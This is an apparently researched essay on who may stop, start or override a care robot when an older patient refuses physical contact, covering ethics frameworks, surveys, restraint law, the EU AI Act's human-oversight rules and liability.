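However, the rule gives caregivers too much power to stop the robot. Suppose a feeding robot is Rosa's only way to eat without help, and her daughter stops it whenever it reaches for the cake. The daughter is deciding what her mother eats, even though she never makes the robot touch her. Rosa should therefore be able to restart the robot whenever she wants, unless there is a danger such as a torn strap. A therapist may also withhold a machine she thinks is unsafe, just as a doctor needn't prescribe every drug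 a patient asks for.

### Four hard cases

Suppose Rosa trips while a walking robot is beside her. Nobody has time to give a command, so someone, ideally Rosa, has to decide beforehand whether the robot may catch her. If she has told the robot that it may, it acts on her instruction, but that permission ends once she is steady. If the robot then lowers her into a chair and keeps her there because her daughter thinks she has walked enough, that is a new contact she hasn't agreed to.

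Halfway through a lift, Rosa may say "put me down" while her daughter says "keep going, the chair's right there". The robot should take Rosa to the nearest safe place. That may well be the chair, but the daughter's instruction shouldn't affect the choice.

The rule gives legal substitute decision-makers too much power, as in the case of a soiled patient who fights off a wash. If he lacks capacity and staying dirty would seriously harm him, his substitute may be able to authorise a wash that he resists. But a nurse should do that wash by hand, for the reasons given earlier, so the substitute shouldn't be able to order a robot to continue. If the patient has capacity, staff can only explain the risk to his skin and offer the wash again later.

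The half of the rule that lets anyone stop a robot causes problems when the robot acts as a barrier. A robot might stand in the doorway of a care home because a resident with dementia has twice walked into traffic, and a delivery driver could let the resident out by telling it to move. Stopping a robot that is touching someone usually makes the person safer, but stopping one that blocks a door can put the person in danger. Only named staff should control such a robot, and they should first try something gentler, such as walking with the resident.

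### The ACCOMPANY framework

The European project ACCOMPANY adapted Care-O-bot, a robot that moves around the home, fetches things and gives reminders, as a companion for frail older people who live alone. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, proposed an ethical framework for it with six values:

- Autonomy: setting one's own goals and choosing how to reach them.
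- Independence: carrying out one's goals without other people's permission, help or resources.
- Enablement: having the means to reach one's goals.
- Safety: being able to avoid pain or harm.
- Privacy: pursuing one's goals unobserved.
- Social connectedness: often seeing or talking to the people one cares about, and being able to meet new people safely if one wants to.

When a patient's autonomy conflicts with other values, even safety, autonomy should normally take priority. Sorell and Draper give the example of a middle-aged man whose daughter cooks for him and does his laundry. Nobody thinks this entitles her to choose his friends. Younger adults who are forgetful or can't move easily also keep the right to make their own mistakes. Sorell and Draper see no reason to treat an older person with decision-making capacity differently, especially when technology can make up for some of the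 physical decline.

Under the framework, the robot should rank its user's orders above those of visitors, and it shouldn't normally report on her or let anyone in without her permission. If she would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame, she can switch off the robot's reminders to use it. If a bath overflows, the robot may turn off the water, but it should then ask her, rather than an outsider, what to do next.

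Sorell and Draper accept some limits. A robot should refuse to drop its user from a balcony even if she asks, because it couldn't normally tell whether she was competent to make that request. It may also sometimes report a fall against her wishes. They want a high threshold for such interference because a cautious safety rule could leave an older person with hardly any choices. But they accept that a fall that is minor at 45 may not be at 90.

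The framework may seem unfair to carers. If Rosa insists on walking without a frame and breaks her hip, her daughter may have to give up work. Sorell and Draper consider whether older people should have less freedom to take risks the more they depend on others. They aren't persuaded, and they put the burden of proof on carers who want a veto. But they say the trade-off doesn't arise for their robot, because its users have only moderate disabilities and almost full cognitive function. It does arise for Rosa, who depends on her daughter. The daughter's interests are a good reason to limit what she has to do, and she can tell Rosa that she won't stay at home all day in case of a fall, but those interests don't justify using a machine on Rosa's body.

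Sorell and Draper find rehabilitation a difficult case, because physiotherapists often coax patients and sometimes coerce them. They suggest that the answer may depend on what the user agreed to when the robot arrived. A health service could take back an exercise device that nobody uses. But a robot with several functions might also bring meals and provide company, and a patient who would lose all that by skipping her exercises could hardly consent to them freely. The clinic should make a separate agreement for each function, so that refusing the exercises ends only the exercises.

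### What older people said about the conflicts

ACCOMPANY researchers asked 123 people about such conflicts in 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK. The participants were 55 older people, 30 family and other informal carers, and 38 professional carers. *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, by Draper, Sorell and colleagues, reports only what the older people said, so it leaves out the carers, who are the most likely to want to overrule the patient.

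The older participants discussed four fictional householders and usually gave great weight to the householder's wishes. One French participant said that when elderly people say no, "it should be no". But many thought it acceptable to put some pressure on Frank, who resisted an online fishing forum that might have given him more company. One suggested that his daughter could add the forum to the robot and let him discover it. Another suggested pretending to have pressed the wrong button, which would be deception.

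Another householder, Marie, didn't want to walk because it was uncomfortable. Some participants thought that by accepting the robot she had agreed to cooperate with it. Draper and colleagues take this view seriously, but add that under healthcare ethics she could still withdraw her consent. Nobody should compel her to walk, although she might lose the robot.

Louis didn't want the robot to tell anyone when he fell. Participants sympathised with his wish to try to get up by himself, but were uncomfortable with a robot that would never call for help, even if he couldn't get up. They disagreed about how serious a fall had to be before the robot should call. One way to avoid an override is to let Louis set the limit himself. The robot could ask if he wants help and wait, say, 20 minutes if he says no. It would call someone if he didn't answer, or was still on the floor after that, because he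 had told it to.

Participants were giving opinions about fictional people, and they assumed that the householder had agreed to have the robot. The framework's creators also led the analysis. The discussions still show that people who value autonomy highly may disagree about persuasion and safety.

### Should a robot obey a patient against medical advice?

Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports an online poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank. The poll drew 325 responses and covered two cases. In the first, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who can't fetch things for herself, orders her care robot to bring her a drink after her doctor has told her to stop drinking. In the second, Jack, who is severely obese and has had a stroke, asks for junk food.

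More than three quarters of respondents said the robot should obey the patient at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but under half said so if someone else owned it. Almost half of those who said it should always obey a patient who owned it switched to "never" when it had a different owner. Yet when the poll asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents were evenly split.

The poll can't show what the public thinks, because respondents chose to take part. The usual margin of error, about five percentage points for a random sample of 325 people, doesn't apply. Suppose exactly half the public wanted robots to obey, and those people were twice as likely to answer. The poll would then show 67% in favour, and collecting more responses in the same way wouldn't help. The switch in answers between the two ownership questions is better evidence, since the same people answered both,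 but asking the questions together may have suggested that ownership ought to matter.

Ownership seems relevant to which services a robot provides. A hospital that lends Emma a robot needn't have it fetch gin, as long as the hospital tells her beforehand. The argument for fetching it is that other adults with the same habit can walk to the cupboard, so the robot's refusal restricts her only because she is disabled. Ownership is irrelevant to what the robot does to her body, just as owning needles gives a hospital no right to inject anyone.

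One respondent proposed that the robot should refuse once or twice and then obey. This is a reasonable compromise for a glass of wine, but it would be a terrible rule when a daughter orders the robot to keep washing her mother against her mother's wishes, because the daughter would only have to repeat the order.

Robohub's *Survey* (2016) asked readers what a robot may do when Annie, an elderly woman living at home, refuses her medication. The article reports no results. The survey's designers, Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems, argued that the best way to choose a robot's rules is to ask patients, families and professionals. This is better than leaving the rules to engineers, but a majority can't consent for Annie. Even if 90% of people would accept a robot that nagged them every hour about their pills, she could be among the other 10%. The designers accept that if answers vary widely,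 users may need to adjust their own robots.

### When does a robot restrain someone?

A robot that holds a patient or blocks her way may be a form of restraint. In England, the Mental Capacity Act protects a carer who restrains someone without capacity only if the conditions on necessity and proportion described earlier are met. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Law and Guidance in relation to restraint*, official guidance is that carers should also consider less restrictive options first and, where possible, ask others involved in the person's care. The Act offers no such protection to someone who restrains Rosa while she has capacity.

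39 Essex Chambers also describes a 2013 judgment that the Metropolitan Police had acted unlawfully in restraining an autistic boy after removing him from a swimming pool. He suffered psychological trauma but no physical injury. A robot that stays within every force limit can therefore still be part of an unlawful restraint.

Under German civil law, staff in an institution need a court's approval before they regularly, or for long periods, use mechanical devices, drugs or other means to deprive a person under guardianship of liberty. Hirsnik and Allikmets (2018), in *Restraining at Care Institutions, Evaluated from the Standpoint of Penal Law*, analyse restraint in Estonian care homes under criminal law. They rely largely on German law because Estonia has very little case law or legal writing on the subject. They focus on caretakers but say largely the same considerations apply to others,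 such as visitors.

The Queensland Government's *Restrictive practices in aged care* noted that the Aged Care Act 1997 contained no provisions on restrictive practices. It concluded that using such practices without legal justification was unlawful and amounted to elder abuse. Australia has since replaced that Act, but the reasoning is useful for robots. The lack of a law on robots that block doorways doesn't give carers permission to use them.

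English law treats restraint as something a person does, so a court would probably look at whoever set up the robot or gave it the command. These are likely answers for some common cases:

| What the robot does | Is someone using it to restrain the patient? |
|---|---|
| It stands by the door, asks where she is going, and moves aside | Probably not |
| It stays in the doorway when she tries to pass | Yes, even if she gives up without a struggle |
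| It keeps her strapped into an arm trainer after she asks to get out | Yes |
| It stops her wheelchair at the kerb because she chose that setting | Probably not, if she can change the setting |

Under the UK Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling, a resident without capacity may be giving valid consent to a robot that keeps him indoors if he knows what it does and is happy about it, but not if he rattles the door handle every afternoon.

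### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, will soon require someone to oversee certain robots. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice faults and avoid trusting it too readily. They must also be able to override its output and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a button or something similar.

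"Override" here means overruling the machine, so the article doesn't entitle a carer to overrule a patient. It doesn't put the patient in charge either, and a hospital could apparently comply by giving Rosa's therapist a stop button that Rosa can't reach. On a better reading, the overseer must at least be able to find out that Rosa has refused, because the article's purpose includes preventing risks to fundamental rights, and a robot that carries on after a refusal poses such a risk.

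Hospitals and care homes that use these systems are "deployers" under the Act and have their own duties. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A therapist who has to ask a manager before stopping the robot doesn't have the necessary authority. Deployers must also suspend use and report the risk if they have reason to think that normal use may endanger someone, and they must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Recital 13* excludes people who use a system in a personal, non-professional activity, so Rosa's daughter would have none of these duties at home.

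The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable updated in October 2026, lists their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date applies to most robots that touch patients. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced these dates, says the rules were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. By October 2026, only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared.

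Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only given itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. For patients, it seems more worrying that the stop-button rule will arrive later and that many robots may be exempt from it for years. A maker that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the cut-off date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

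The rules also differ between types of robot. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that the EU AI Act's high-risk rules will still cover medical devices, which would include an arm trainer that uses AI for a safety function and needs outside assessment. Machinery, such as a household humanoid, no longer falls directly under most of the Act, but the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

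### Remote operators and manufacturers

Someone outside the room can also overrule Rosa. If a household robot can't work out how to help her into a cardigan, a company employee may take control of it remotely. The operator sees her through a camera, may not hear her clearly, and may have other customers waiting. Before touching her, the operator should say who they are and what they are about to do, and wait for her to agree. If the connection fails, the robot should let go of her safely on its own.

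The robot should also enforce a refusal locally. Once Rosa says "stop", its software should reject any command to resume until she agrees in the room. An operator who sends "continue" before that would get an error message, even if they are sure she didn't mean it.

A manufacturer can overrule patients it has never met. If its program makes a robot resume washing eight seconds after a patient pushes it away, the robot will override her refusal every time. Even a small change to a robot's settings can affect many people. In the earlier example, a robot makes 40 contacts during a daily bath, the patient refuses 2% of them, and a detector catches 95% of those refusals. If the company cut the detector's sensitivity to 90% to reduce needless stops, the robot would miss one more refusal per 1,000 contacts, or about 15 more per patient per year. Across 10,000 homes, that is nearly 150,000 more contacts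 a year against patients' will.

Such a company may have a good reason, since needless stops leave people wet and cold. But it should test the change with patients, tell them about it, and let them keep the more cautious setting.

### Robots that decline a caregiver's command

If Rosa's refusal is to stand, the robot has to say no to her daughter. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) lists five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts a command. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, and be free to do it now. It must also be obliged to do it, given its own role and the speaker's, and the action must not break any moral or social norm.

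The daughter's command to "carry on" meets the practical conditions. Her role in the household entitles her to give the robot many orders, such as to fetch a glass or charge itself. But her authority over the robot doesn't extend to her mother's arm, so the command isn't permissible.

An experiment by Briggs and colleagues suggests that people listen when a robot objects. Participants told a small humanoid to knock down towers of drinks cans. The robot had just finished building the red tower, and it protested when told to destroy it. Nearly all the participants who still had other towers standing responded by sending the robot to one of those. Between a third and a half ended the task before the robot had run out of protests. After three repeated requests, however, the robot knocked the red tower down.

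Rosa's daughter would probably insist for longer than the people in the experiment, because she believes her mother's recovery is at stake and they had only a tower of cans to consider. A robot that eventually gives in wouldn't protect Rosa. The robot in the experiment also acted distressed, but Rosa's robot doesn't need to. It can give the true reason: "No. Rosa has asked me to stop. I'll start again if she says yes."

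The wording should be that direct. Briggs and colleagues cite research suggesting that a robot that responds to an improper command by asking for clarification can have a bad influence on the speaker and bystanders. Asking the daughter "Are you sure?" would suggest that her certainty is enough to justify the command.

The robot may have misheard, perhaps because Rosa was talking to the television. The daughter can ask her mother, who can clear it up in a few seconds. A robot should never use these conditions to reject a request to stop touching someone.

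### Telling family or doctors about a refusal

Even if the robot declines to continue, it can undermine Rosa's decision by reporting it. A patient who knows that her daughter will call, worried, after every refusal may stop refusing. Sorell and Draper's rule against reporting without permission would prevent this, although some of the older people in the ACCOMPANY groups were comfortable with healthcare professionals seeing data on how much a person had moved.

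In *Regulating Care Robots*, Blake (2020) argues for confidentiality in American healthcare because patients who don't trust providers to keep their secrets may mislead them or avoid treatment. Designers want patients to trust and like robots, which makes confidentiality harder to protect. Some residents of a French nursing home told a robot called Zora things they wouldn't otherwise have shared. Rosa might tell a robot that she doesn't want a bath because her daughter is rough with her.

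Rosa's therapist needs to know that she ended the session after ten minutes, because this affects the next one, but doesn't need a recording of what she said. Her daughter should find out only if Rosa agrees. If Rosa refuses a medicine and missing it could be dangerous, the robot should first explain the danger and ask whether it may call her doctor. It should report against her wishes only in an emergency, and it should tell her when it does.

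The robot should still keep a record of refusals, and Rosa should be able to see it. If somebody overrules her, the record may be her best evidence, particularly since she may not remember the details.

### Who answers for harm

Deciding who commands the robot doesn't settle who is responsible when it injures someone. Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution of Responsibility During the Usage of AI-Based Exoskeletons*, discuss AiBle, a British-French project to build an arm exoskeleton for stroke patients. The exoskeleton's AI suggests how difficult the exercises should be. The therapist discusses the suggestion with the patient and makes the final decision with the patient's approval. The procedure doesn't cover cases where the patient withholds approval. Zhang and colleagues leave open who is responsible, and Blake lists liability among the questions that regulators still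 have to answer.

Suppose Rosa says "stop", her daughter presses "continue" in a caregiver app, and the robot injures Rosa's shoulder. The daughter gave the command. The manufacturer could easily have foreseen this use, but built an app that allowed it. If a clinic lent Rosa the robot, it could have turned the feature off. Any of the three could have prevented the injury alone, so none is excused by the others' fault. How a court would divide the damages depends on the country.

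Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider, usually the manufacturer. A hospital whose technicians disabled the stop control on patients' robots would probably take on those duties.

Staff may worry more about being blamed for obeying a refusal than for overruling it. If Rosa ends her sessions early and regains less movement, her therapist hasn't wronged her, as long as Rosa knew what she might be giving up. Managers should say so clearly, because a therapist who fears a complaint about poor progress has a reason to press "continue".

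### Who may command what in Rosa's case

In this table, Rosa has capacity in every row except the last. "Continue" doesn't include moving her to the nearest safe position after she says stop.

| Who | Stop the robot? | Start it? | Continue after Rosa refuses? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Always | Yes, within the therapist's safety limits | Only she can change her answer | It is her body |
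| Her daughter | Yes, until Rosa wants to resume | Only if Rosa has agreed | No | She can try to persuade her mother without using the machine |
| Her therapist | Yes, and she may withhold an unsafe robot | Only if Rosa agrees at that session | No | She knows which exercises are safe, but Rosa decides whether to do them |
| A remote operator | Yes | Only after an introduction and Rosa's yes | No | The operator sees and hears only part of what is happening |
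| The manufacturer | Yes, through built-in safety stops | No | No | One setting affects every patient, and the company knows none of them |
| A visitor | Yes, until Rosa wants to resume | No | No | A visitor may notice distress, but doesn't know what Rosa agreed to |
| Her legal substitute, if she loses capacity | Yes | Yes, if Rosa seems willing | No | If care is necessary despite her resistance, a person should give it by hand |
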